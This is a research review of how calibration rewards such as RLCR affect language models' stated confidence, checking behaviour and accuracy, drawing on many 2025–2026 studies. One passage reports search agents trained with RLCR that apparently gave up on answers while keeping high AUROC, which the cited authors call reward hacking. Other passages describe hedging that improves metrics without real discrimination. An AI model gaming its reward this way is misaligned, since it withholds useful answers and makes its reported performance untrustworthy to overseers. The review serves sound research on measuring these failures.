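Wang and colleagues found that RLCR's AUROC did not rise during the training of Qwen3-8B, but on eight held-out math sets it averaged 0.82, compared with 0.73 for the binary reward. Repeated runs with three random seeds gave nearly the same figure for RLCR. The gain over the binary reward varied between sets. On AIME 2024, AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.94, and RLCR's Brier score was 0.13, far below the 0.24 from giving every answer the same confidence. On MinervaMath, AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.62 while expected calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.23, so the model mostly just became less sure on that set.

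Their warm-up, which teaches a wide range of confidence values by imitation, raised the average AUROC further, to 0.86. It used only Qwen3-8B's own solutions, labelled with higher confidence for right answers and easier questions, whereas Damani and colleagues' warm-up included analyses by a stronger model. A model can therefore get much better at separating right answers from wrong ones without being taught to verify them, which makes it harder to credit verification for the gain in Damani and colleagues' experiment.

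RLCR did less well outside mathematics in Wang and colleagues' tests. Its AUROC on eight general datasets was 0.69, compared with 0.64 for the binary reward, but its average Brier score was 0.31, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 44% confidence in every answer. Damani and colleagues' math-trained model also scored worse than constant confidence would have, at 0.28 compared with 0.25. Their HotpotQA model did not, perhaps because its training included many questions with missing evidence.

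Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, compared several calibration rewards on models of 7 and 30 billion parameters. They trained on Big-Math problems and, like Damani and colleagues, left out the division by the standard deviation. The table shows three of the 30-billion-parameter models. CoCA-lite states its confidence before reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Flat-confidence Brier | Actual Brier | AUROC |
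|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.166 | 0.53 |
| RLCR | 82.6% | 0.029 | 0.144 | 0.110 | 0.81 |
| CoCA-lite | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.142 | 0.143 | 0.51 |

CoCA-lite does almost nothing but hedge. Its calibration error is slightly lower than RLCR's, but its Brier score is what it would get by giving 83% confidence to every answer, and its confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. RLCR's confidence removes about a quarter of the base-rate uncertainty. Finlay and colleagues chose each model's best checkpoint using the same problems they report results on. This makes all the figures look slightly better than they should, but it could not produce a gap this large.

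Finlay and colleagues work at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, and their experiments used the architectures of two Cohere models, Command R7B and North Mini Code. So at least one commercial developer has tried calibration rewards on models of up to 30 billion parameters, though these are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. The paper is not evidence that Cohere trains its products this way.

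Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) report a less favorable result in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA and tested them on four datasets without supporting passages. Compared with the untrained versions, RLCR lowered average calibration error for all three models, but it also lowered AUROC, from 0.74–0.79 to 0.68–0.70. They conclude that models trained with RLCR drift towards giving nearly the same confidence for every answer.

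Their comparison doesn't establish this, because they measured confidence in two different ways. For the untrained models, they sampled 16 answers to each question and measured how far the answers agreed in meaning. For RLCR, they used the confidence stated with a single answer. The result shows that agreement among 16 answers can separate right answers from wrong ones better than one stated number, though it takes much more computation. An AUROC of about 0.7 is also well above the 0.5 that a constant confidence would give.

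*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) applies rewards based on the Brier score to an agent, a 7-billion-parameter model that carries out tasks in several steps. Early in each task, where the success rate was 20.1%, the Brier score fell from 0.229 to 0.137–0.157, depending on the reward. Predicting 20.1% every time would have scored 0.161, so learning the success rate accounts for 74% to 95% of the improvement. But AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, also rose by 0.05 to 0.10. Over whole tasks, the untrained agent could already separate the two well, since it succeeded on 56% of the quarter of tasks it was most confident about.

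### Sorting questions or sorting answers?

A high AUROC can also come from recognising which questions are hard. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% of answers right, and half are hard, with 30% right. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every easy question and 30% to every hard one has an AUROC of 0.81. Its resolution is 0.09, nearly the same as that of the check in the worked example. Yet it has not checked any of its answers, and its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers to the same question.

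Some of RLCR's sorting is probably of this kind. In the HotpotQA experiment, it reached its highest AUROC, 0.80, on the version with missing passages, where the model can lower its confidence as soon as it detects that evidence is missing. In one example, the passages list several films with the actor Jacques Sernas but never give his nationality. The model answered "French", mentioned the lack of direct information and gave a confidence of 40%.

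Question difficulty might also explain why Wang and colleagues saw AUROC stagnate in training but rise in testing. Their training procedure discarded questions on which all eight attempts were right or all were wrong. If they measured AUROC on the remaining questions, the model could raise it only a little by recognising very easy or very hard questions. The internal signals a model might draw on seem to have a similar limit. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports that a probe of Qwen3-14B's activations on factual questions had an AUROC of only 0.65 among answers to the same question, lower than its overall AUROC on every dataset.

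There is some evidence that models trained with RLCR also distinguish between answers to the same question. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers per question and took a vote, weighting each answer by its stated confidence. Averaged over seven datasets, this was more accurate than a simple majority vote. Weighting can only help if right answers tend to get more confidence than competing wrong answers. The researchers also compared 16 fresh solutions to a question with 16 analyses of one fixed solution. Confidence varied noticeably more across the fresh solutions, so it depends on the particular solution as well as the question.

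Finlay and colleagues measured how much a model's confidence changes as it works on a problem. With their method, CALIBER, the model states its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. On unfamiliar datasets, the 7-billion-parameter model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and fell by an average of 3.6 points when it was wrong. Working through the problem therefore gave the model some information about whether its answer was right, though not much. That information could have come from how smoothly the solution went, without a separate check.

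### What the written analysis adds

In an RLCR response, a check that affects only confidence is most likely to appear in the analysis between the answer and the confidence number. Damani and colleagues had the trained model skip this analysis in the test mentioned earlier, and they also asked the binary-reward model to write one.

| HotpotQA | Accuracy | Tokens | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
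| RLCR | 62.1% | 249 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| RLCR without analysis | 61.7% | 113 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Binary reward with analysis | 62.3% | 224 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 92 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Most of RLCR's improvement remained without the written analysis of uncertainty, and adding that analysis to a model not trained with RLCR helped little. The RLCR-trained model had evidently learned to state lower confidence whether or not it wrote the analysis first.

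The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much resolution the analysis adds. The squared calibration error can't be smaller than the square of the ECE, and it equals that square if the gap between confidence and accuracy is the same size in every group. On that assumption, resolution is the base-rate uncertainty plus the squared ECE minus the Brier score:

with analysis: 0.235 + 0.001 − 0.21 = 0.026

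without analysis: 0.236 + 0.008 − 0.23 = 0.014.

The analysis thus adds about 0.012 to the model's resolution. That is nearly half of the total, but only about an eighth of what the check in the worked example would add. Because of rounding alone, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.022. The estimate would also be too high if calibration gaps were more uneven without the analysis than with it. The same calculation gives a resolution of only 0.001 for the binary-reward model with an analysis.

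Leaving out the analysis hurt more on the six unfamiliar datasets. The average Brier score rose from 0.21 to 0.26 and the calibration error rose by the same amount, while accuracy hardly changed. Scores averaged over such different datasets can't be split in the same way, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from being worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Removing the analysis at test time shows how much the finished model relies on that text, but not how well a model would do if it had never learned to write one. The RLCR model was always trained with an analysis, so part of the drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar format. A model trained without the analysis might learn to put the same information directly into its confidence score, as the models in *Rewarding Doubt* did, reaching an AUROC of about 0.9 with no written reasoning about their confidence.

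The test may also understate the benefit of checking, because it leaves the reasoning before the answer in place. If RLCR had taught the model to recompute its results there, both versions would keep that benefit. The test also doesn't separate the effect of the analysis's content from that of its length, because it compares 136 tokens of analysis with none rather than with 136 tokens of other text.

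## Do models trained on confidence check more?

Training a model to state its confidence can change its reasoning even when the training signal covers only the confidence number. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, trained two small models this way and found that one began to check its work far more often.

### Training on the confidence number alone

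Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B were trained on about 750 grade-school math problems from GSM8K. Each model first answered every problem ten times, and the percentage of right answers became its confidence label for that problem, so seven right answers gave a label of 70. The model was then trained to give this label when shown the problem, a solution and a request for its confidence.

| Test set | Model | Accuracy | Average tokens | AUROC |
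|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama, 3B | 68.7% → 71.3% | 227 → 289 | 0.51 → 0.81 |
| GSM8K | Qwen, 1.5B | 67.9% → 69.6% | 250 → 292 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| MATH-500 | Llama, 3B | 41.2% → 56.6% | 417 → 559 | 0.50 → 0.63 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen, 1.5B | 55.0% → 56.4% | 445 → 478 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama, 3B | 65.4% → 69.5% | 211 → 293 | 0.54 → 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen, 1.5B | 52.1% → 56.8% | 106 → 115 | 0.54 → 0.62 |

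Answers became longer and more accurate in every case, including on harder math and on science questions that the models had not trained on. GPT-4.1, which Jang and colleagues used as a judge, found self-verification in 20% of the Llama model's GSM8K answers after training, compared with under 1.5% before. The checking was concentrated in low-confidence answers, which were also much longer. Answers in the lowest confidence group averaged nearly five times the model's usual length before training, although Jang and colleagues note that some low-confidence answers fell into long, repetitive loops.

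This was supervised training, with no Brier score or other reward, so the reasoning got no credit for leading to a better estimate. The reasoning could still change because the model uses the same parameters for every token. An update that makes "30" more likely after a shaky solution also slightly changes what the model writes in its next solution. The extra checking was therefore a side effect. RLCR does give credit to the reasoning tokens, so this experiment doesn't show how a model responds to that incentive.

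The labels were also the same for every attempt at a question, right or wrong, so the models mainly learned to recognize hard questions. This can raise AUROC without any checking.

### What the controls leave open

Jang and colleagues trained the Llama model again with random confidence labels to test whether the content of the labels mattered. The table combines the differences they report with their main results on GSM8K.

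| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 0.21 | 227 |
| Random labels | 69.2% | 0.11 | 239 |
| Correct labels | 71.3% | 0.06 | 289 |

About four fifths of the extra length appeared only with correct labels, which is good evidence that learning about its own success rate changed how the model reasoned. The evidence on accuracy is weaker, because a difference of 2.1 points between two single runs on 1,319 test questions could easily be chance. Random labels also halved the calibration error, although they carried no information about any question, so much of the improvement in calibration was hedging. The most important comparison here is how often each model checked its work, but Jang and colleagues don't report this for the model with random labels.

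In a second test, they had the model state its confidence right after the question, before any reasoning. Accuracy fell below the untrained model's, most sharply when they removed a penalty that kept the reasoning close to the original model's. They suggest that the model learned to express uncertainty at the expense of solving the problem. Training on confidence can therefore improve or damage reasoning as a side effect. A run with random labels in this format would show whether the damage came from what the model learned about its confidence or from the unfamiliar order.

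The third test looks the most impressive. When the model stated a confidence of 30 or below, Jang and colleagues told it that its confidence was low and asked it to try another approach. Accuracy rose by 56 percentage points in the lowest-confidence group and by 21 points in the group at 30. Across all 226 low-confidence questions, the model got about 106 more right.

The test had no comparison group that got a second attempt with an ordinary prompt. The first attempts also put confidence before the answer, which itself lowers accuracy, so the second prompt may have partly undone that loss. A well-calibrated model would expect to get about one in ten questions right in the group at confidence 10. The 55-point gain in that group suggests that the model could already answer many of these questions. The test shows that low confidence can help a user choose which questions to retry, but not that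 the model would use its confidence this way without being told.

### Hard questions make answers long anyway

Low-confidence answers could be longer simply because hard questions need more steps and also lower the model's confidence. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, found that answer length predicts errors in models without special confidence training. They tested four reasoning models of 32 billion parameters and two of 7 billion on ten datasets. For one of the larger models, OpenThinker2, length alone separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.73. Length predicted errors about as well when the prompt didn't ask the model for its confidence.

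They then looked at 10,000 math problems grouped by difficulty, as rated by GPT-4o. Right answers were longer on harder problems, which fits this explanation. But within each difficulty level, both length and stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. Difficulty is therefore probably not the whole explanation, although problems with the same rating can differ in how hard they are for a particular model. An attempt can also go badly on a problem of ordinary difficulty, and the model may then write more and end up less confident.

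Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, gives difficulty a larger role. On MATH-500, length predicted correctness about equally well in models with and without a reasoning mode, with average AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.88. Devic and colleagues had found that length becomes a useful signal only after reasoning training. Althoubi attributes the disagreement to their use of mostly knowledge and multiple-choice questions, where length varies much less than in open-ended math. *U-Space* (2026) also found that wrong answers were longer on all four of its benchmarks, with medians 1.3 to 4.8 times those of correct answers, but the lengths overlapped so much that they are a poor guide to whether a single answer is correct.

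This weakens one part of Jang and colleagues' evidence. The link between low confidence and long answers appears in models that weren't trained on confidence, so it can't show that low confidence triggers checking. The comparison before and after training still holds. After training, the same model wrote 27% more on the same test set, so difficulty can't explain the increase.

Length alone is unlikely to explain the increase in checking in Jang and colleagues' experiment. The share of answers with self-verification rose at least thirteenfold, while average length rose by about a quarter. Longer answers might still inflate a count of checks, because more text gives a judge more chances to find a phrase like "let me double-check." Althoubi shows that length can strongly affect a similar count. For Qwen3-8B, the number of words such as "maybe," "wait" and "perhaps" in an answer predicted errors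 well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but this fell to 0.47 after a correction for length.

The training algorithm can also make wrong answers longer. The original form of GRPO divides each response's training signal by its length, so a wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token if it is long. When Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, its wrong answers on TriviaQA averaged 2,846 characters and its right answers averaged 795. With a variant that omits the division, the averages were 1,314 and 1,003. Researchers who measured only length in an experiment on RLCR could mistake this effect for checking.

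### Most rechecks change nothing

Even if models do check their work more, their answers may not improve. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied how ordinary reasoning models check their work, using GPT-5 to classify each step of their responses. Steps in which the model commented on or revised its own reasoning often made up a third or more of the total. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of these were rechecks of an earlier result, and the rest were mostly changes of strategy. Only about 5% to 15% of the rechecks found an error. Such steps were also most common on MATH-500, which is easier than the competition problems in the study, so the models did not check most on the questions they were most likely to get wrong.

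A recheck that finds no error can still be informative. Suppose a model's answers are right 90% of the time, and a check passes every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones. It passes 93 answers in 100, which is within the range that Long and colleagues found. An answer that passes is right with probability 0.97, and one that fails is certainly wrong. Under RLCR, this check raises the average reward from 0.81 to 0.87 even if the model can't change its answer. A check is uninformative if it is as likely to pass a wrong answer as a right one, and counting confirmations can't show whether it is.

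Long and colleagues' intervention is more informative. Whenever the model began a recheck, they inserted a sentence stating that no further checking was needed. In a second version, they inserted it only where similar rechecks had rarely found errors.

| Model | Change in accuracy, all rechecks suppressed | Change in length | Change in accuracy, selected rechecks suppressed | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
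| Qwen3-8B | −1.4 points | −11.4% | +0.5 points | −8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −2.5 points | −11.0% | −0.9 points | −7.8% |
| QwQ-32B | −1.7 points | −12.7% | +0.6 points | −8.9% |

Suppressing every recheck made all three models somewhat less accurate, so some of the checks were useful. The selective version removed at least 70% as many tokens as full suppression did, with almost no average effect on accuracy. Most of the rechecking text therefore seems not to have affected the models' answers, though it might have affected a confidence stated afterwards.

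Self-verification appeared in about 20% of the Llama model's answers (264 of 1,319), while its accuracy rose by 2.7 points, or about 35 answers. Even if checking produced the whole improvement, a net of only about one checked answer in eight went from wrong to right. Jang and colleagues' method could have added a modest amount of useful checking and a good deal of checking that only confirmed the answer. To separate the two, someone would have to remove the checks from the trained model's reasoning and see which answers changed.

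### Rewarding confidence in the reasoning

*RL-ARC* comes closer to testing a calibration reward's effect on reasoning, because it applies reinforcement learning to the whole response. The model states a confidence q in its answer, as under RLCR, and a second confidence r in its reasoning. With the default settings of *RL-ARC*, the reward is

right answer: 1 − (1 − q)² − 0.4 × (q − r)²

wrong answer: −q² − 0.15 × r².

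The two confidences should be high and close together if the answer is right, and both low if it is wrong. The reward still depends only on whether the answer is right, so a sound argument that ends in a slip counts as bad reasoning, and a lucky guess counts as good reasoning.

This adds little incentive to check. In the earlier worked example, the check raises the best attainable average reward by 0.098, compared with 0.092 under RLCR. If *RL-ARC* changes the reasoning much more than RLCR does, a larger reward for checking is a less likely cause than the prompt, which asks the model to assess its reasoning, or some other effect of training. The reward is also no longer quite proper, because a model with a 60% chance of being right does best by stating q = 0.57 and r = 0.46.

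*RL-ARC* measures the quality of reasoning by counting "shallow reasoning," meaning right answers with incorrect or irrelevant reasoning, as a share of all answers. A language model judges whether the reasoning supports the correct answer. On unfamiliar tasks, the *RL-ARC* model reduced shallow reasoning more than RLCR did, relative to the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. RLCR gave more wrong answers, which can't count as shallow, so the difference in accuracy doesn't explain RLCR's higher share of shallow reasoning. *RL-ARC* acknowledges that the judge makes mistakes. The measure also doesn't detect checking, because an argument can support its conclusion without containing a check.

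The accuracy results add to the earlier evidence on whether RLCR makes answers worse.

| Model and training data | Familiar tasks: binary | RLCR | RL-ARC | Unfamiliar tasks: binary | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 47.6% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, math | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 47.2% | 51.0% | 51.6% |
| Llama-8B, math | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 40.5% | 42.1% | 43.3% |
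| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 56.3% | 54.7% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 43.6% | 45.4% |

On familiar tasks, RLCR was less accurate than the binary reward in every comparison. The largest loss was 7.4 points, for the Llama model, but about 5 of those points came from a single set of 40 competition problems, so it is less alarming than it looks. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR was more accurate in three of the four comparisons. The clearest case is the model trained on HotpotQA, which got 66% of GSM8K right after RLCR and 49% after training with the binary reward. The untrained model got 73%, so both kinds of training made it worse at arithmetic, but RLCR did less damage. This may be because RLCR led the model to check more, or because the binary reward taught it to answer HotpotQA questions with little reasoning, a habit that would hurt it in math.

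A further control suggests that checking isn't needed to explain most of the calibration gain. *RL-ARC* shuffles the trained model's confidence numbers at random among its answers, which keeps their distribution but removes any connection with particular answers. For Qwen2.5-7B on familiar tasks, the Brier score was 0.41 for the binary-reward model, 0.25 for the trained model with shuffled confidence and 0.23 with its real confidence. On unfamiliar tasks, the three scores were 0.50, 0.27 and 0.26. About nine tenths or more of the improvement therefore remains after shuffling. *RL-ARC* points out that the real scores are still better than the shuffled ones, but the difference is small.

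### Counting checks in agents that use tools

A model's checks are easier to count when it makes them with a tool, such as web search or code execution, because every call is recorded. Each call also returns information that was not already in the model's activations. If calibration rewards encourage checking, agents trained with them should make more of these calls, or concentrate them on answers they are less sure of.

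The type of tool matters, though. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with tools and a suitable prompt, and after reinforcement learning in tool use without a calibration reward. The table gives the model's average confidence on questions that it got wrong in all three settings.

| Test set | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
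|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues explain that code can fail with an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, which the model may take as support for its answer. But search was tested on factual questions and code on math, so the tool may not be the only cause. *Look It Up* (2025) reports the same effect of search in much larger commercial models. With web search, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered more questions correctly but became overconfident, and the effect was stronger in the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. An extra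 search is therefore a check only if the agent treats a poor result as a reason for doubt.

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents with three calibration rewards. The first was the RLCR reward, and the second gave the Brier term a weight of one third. The third, MSCR (Margin-Separated Calibration Reward), gives 1 + β₁ × [1 − (1 − q)²] for a right answer and −β₂ × q² for a wrong one. A right answer therefore always gets at least 1 more than a wrong one. When β₁ and β₂ are equal, MSCR is the binary reward plus β times the RLCR reward. When both are 0.5, it is 1.5 times the second reward.

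| Accuracy | Binary reward | RLCR | Brier weight 1/3 | MSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-3B | 43.1% | 22.3% | 44.5% | 45.5% |
| Natural Questions, Qwen3-4B | 45.7% | 28.5% | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1% | 65.2% | 67.7% | 69.3% |
| SimpleQA-verified, Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8% | 21.2% | 35.8% | 36.6% |
| SimpleQA-verified, Qwen3-4B | 42.2% | 33.1% | 40.1% | 41.8% |
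| SimpleQA-verified, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7% | 24.4% | 40.5% | 40.9% |

RLCR reduced accuracy far more for these agents than for most of the models without tools. Its AUROC on Natural Questions was above 0.9 for the two smaller models, and Xuan and colleagues interpret the combination of low accuracy and high AUROC as reward hacking. The pattern is consistent with the agents giving up, because under RLCR an attempt with a 20% chance of success, reported at 20% confidence, earns on average only 0.04 more than a worthless answer at zero confidence. An agent that searches several times also has more chances to break the required format, which is penalized separately, and even a small risk of that penalty could outweigh the 0.04. The other two rewards keep a larger bonus for right answers, and accuracy under them was close to or higher than under the binary reward.

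Counting searches would show whether the RLCR agents had stopped looking for answers or searched as before and then declined to commit to one. It would also show whether the agents trained with MSCR searched more than those trained with the binary reward. Xuan and colleagues report accuracy and calibration but not the number of tool calls, so neither question has an answer yet.

Their experiment with code hints, indirectly, that MSCR did not teach the model to check more. They trained a 3-billion-parameter agent that solves math problems by writing and running Python, once with its usual reward and once with MSCR. On MATH-500, MSCR cut expected calibration error from 0.15 to 0.06 but raised AUROC only from 0.62 to 0.64. If the agent had learned to test its answers by running more code, its confidence should have separated right answers from wrong ones much better than before. Instead, the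 agent seems mostly to have lowered its confidence. On AIME 2024, AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.55, but that is weak evidence because the test has only 30 problems.

The agent in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* shows a similar pattern in a text-based game. Across all steps of its tasks, at least 95% of the improvement in its Brier score could have come from learning that success was rare.

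Researchers can easily count tool calls during training. *SAAS* (2026) counted them for a 3-billion-parameter search agent whose reward discourages unnecessary searches. The average number of searches rose while the agent was learning to use the tool, then fell from about 2.0 per question to below 1.0 once that reward took effect, with little lasting change in answer quality. A reward that targets the number of tool calls can evidently change it a lot. No published experiment appears to have counted tool calls for agents trained with a Brier-type reward, whether small agents like this one or agents built on the leading models of late 2026.

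## Does the stated confidence depend on the written check?

A model can write a check and then state a confidence that doesn't depend on it. In the earlier example, the model wrongly answers 3,942 for 47 × 86. Suppose it then recalculates, gets 4,042 and states 5% confidence in 3,942. The recalculation may have lowered its confidence, or its activations may already have held a sign of the error when it finished writing 3,942, in which case it might have stated 5% without the check. Counting checks can't separate these two cases, because checks would appear more often alongside low confidence in both.

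To separate them, a researcher has to change the check and keep the rest of the response the same.

| Change | If confidence comes from the check | If the model reads out an existing signal |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the recalculation after 3,942 | Rises towards the usual level | Stays near 5% |
| Plant a recalculation that disagrees with a right answer | Falls | Stays high |
| Swap the checks of a right and a wrong attempt | Follows the checks | Stays with the answers |

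Each test needs a control. Deleting a check also shortens the response, so the comparison should include a version in which filler text of the same length replaces the check. A planted check should state its result in a neutral tone, because a model may lower its confidence after any sentence with "maybe" in it. A model whose confidence followed every planted check would produce the results in the middle column even if its own checks were uninformative, so a researcher must also test whether wrong answers fail the model's own checks more often than right ones.

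Some text that looks like checking has almost no effect on the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 314 responses in which the model kept reasoning after it had settled on an answer. The answer never changed over 1,704 such steps, which the paper presents as evidence against genuine verification. This evidence is weak, because a genuine check that passes also leaves the answer unchanged. Stronger evidence is that in 90% of the steps, the model's probability of giving that answer changed by less than 0.001. By comparison, if an answer has an 85% chance of being right, passing the check from the worked example would raise that to 94%. The model's stated confidence could still change, however, because the probability of giving an answer is different from the probability that it is right.

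### Confidence without written reasoning

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) changed the model's activations instead of the text. They gave Gemma 3 27B, a model from their employer Google DeepMind, a TriviaQA question and the answer it had given earlier. After the answer, the prompt had a line break, then instructions to pick one of ten confidence levels without explanation, and then "Confidence:".

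A language model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. The line break comes after the answer but before the request for a confidence, so Gemma's activations there cannot depend on the request. If Gemma computes its confidence only when asked, changing those activations to target confidence should have no effect on the confidence it states.

In their first experiment, which used steering, they took the 25 correct answers with the highest confidence and the 25 with the lowest, and calculated the difference between the two groups' average activations. Adding this difference at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of Gemma's 62 layers, the successive stages of its processing. Steering at the final colon had its strongest effect later, in layers 30 to 35, and steering at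 the token just after the line break had no effect. Something that controls confidence is therefore present before the request arrives.

In a patching experiment, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with averages, so that Gemma no longer had access to the answer, and its confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activation at the line break alone, in layer 25, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the one at the next token recovered none. When they instead left the answer intact and overwrote the line break's activation with an average, the stated confidence was partly disrupted, so Gemma normally uses what is stored there.

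Swapping activations between questions shows that the line break's activation carries information about confidence itself, not only the content of the answer, from which Gemma could compute a confidence later. When the researchers moved the activation from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence caused less change.

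Finally, they blocked attention, which lets one token draw on earlier ones. With a short prompt, stopping the final colon from drawing on the question and answer changed the stated confidence in about 10% of cases, no more than a control did. Stopping the colon from drawing on the line break changed it in about 21%. Stopping the line break from drawing on the answer changed it in about 20%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. Information therefore flows from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. With the original, longer prompt, blocking the direct link between the line break and the colon had no effect, probably because the information also travels through the many tokens in between.

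Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma forms its confidence automatically as it produces the answer, stores it just afterwards and retrieves it when asked. The stored signal carries more information than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained another 38%. These results are the most direct evidence that models read out a stored confidence. The main results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B and for Gemma on math and multiple-choice questions.

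The main experiments don't show how a written check would affect confidence, because the prompt forbade one. Gemma could state a fairly informative confidence without a check (AUROC 0.71), but it might still revise that confidence after reading one. Kumaran and colleagues also hadn't trained any of the models with a calibration reward, which might teach a model to rely more on its checks. The effects they found were partial, and they describe retrieval as the main but not the only route to a stated confidence.

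### Changing only the last step

The step that turns the stored signal into a number can cause overconfidence. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, took wrong answers from two 3-billion-parameter models, replaced each with the correct answer and asked the model for its confidence again. Sometimes confidence rose, as it should, but sometimes it hardly moved or fell sharply. They used the cases where it fell to locate the parts of each model that inflate confidence, which were mainly in the middle and late layers.

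They then shifted the activations of ten such parts at the last token before the confidence, using the same rule for every answer. For Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, expected calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.11 and the Brier score from 0.43 to 0.13. The answers were already complete, and the model did no extra reasoning. A calibration reward could in principle produce most of its improvement by changing only this last step, not the reasoning.

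### A model that reasons first

Kumaran and colleagues repeated their experiments on Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. The model reasoned for up to 1,024 tokens about each TriviaQA question, then rated its answer in a separate step, again without explaining the rating.

Patching the line break after the response still restored a substantial part of the confidence, and swapping still shifted it, mainly upwards. But overwriting the line break no longer disrupted the stated confidence, possibly because information about the confidence could reach the final colon directly from the reasoning. Simple predictors trained on the activations predicted the eventual confidence increasingly well over the course of the reasoning, and about as well at its last token as at the line break.

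This fits a model whose reasoning, including any checks, shapes its confidence, but also one that just becomes more confident as it approaches an answer. Because the line break comes after all the reasoning, changing the break can't show which part of the reasoning produced the confidence. Magistral also gave "almost certain" for about 92% of its answers, which leaves little variation to explain. Swapping individual checks within the reasoning would be a better test.

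### Asking before and after the reasoning

If a model bases its confidence on its written reasoning, it should be less well calibrated when it has to state its confidence before reasoning. Jang and colleagues compared stating confidence before and after the reasoning on GSM8K, using the Llama model they had trained on confidence labels. They plotted accuracy at each level of stated confidence, and the two curves were broadly similar. They conclude that the model's confidence reflects internal uncertainty and doesn't depend heavily on the written reasoning.

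This conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. The training labels mainly taught the model to recognize hard questions, which it can do before it starts. The curves can also be similar even when confidence differs greatly in how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, so comparing AUROC before and after the reasoning would be more informative. Finlay and colleagues did train their CALIBER model with a calibration reward, and reasoning only slightly improved its confidence estimates.

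### Deleting parts of the reasoning

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that written reasoning affects confidence. It compares six reasoning models, mostly of about 32 billion parameters, with versions that don't reason at length. The reasoning models were better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The published tables give two of the six models identical figures throughout, so one set may be a copying error. Higher accuracy doesn't explain the whole advantage. On TriviaQA, GLM-Z1 was only one point more accurate than GLM-4, but its AUROC was 0.78 compared with 0.68.

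The researchers also stopped the models partway through their reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence. On factual questions, where answer accuracy changed little during the reasoning, the reasoning models' confidence generally became steadily more accurate. The other models showed no consistent improvement.

Yoon and colleagues then deleted parts of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning and asked the model for its confidence again. They used GPT-4.1 to rewrite the reasoning without either expressions of doubt, such as "I think" and "maybe", or alternatives and backtracking. This is close to the first test in the table at the start of this section, although the model had not been trained with a calibration reward.

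| Text removed | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning about confidence | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| Expressions of doubt | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Alternatives and backtracking | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| All reasoning | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

Accuracy barely changed except when Yoon and colleagues removed all the reasoning. They conclude that exploring alternatives and backtracking matter most, since removing these steps worsened every measure. Reasoning explicitly about confidence mattered much less, which agrees with the small effect of removing the analysis from RLCR.

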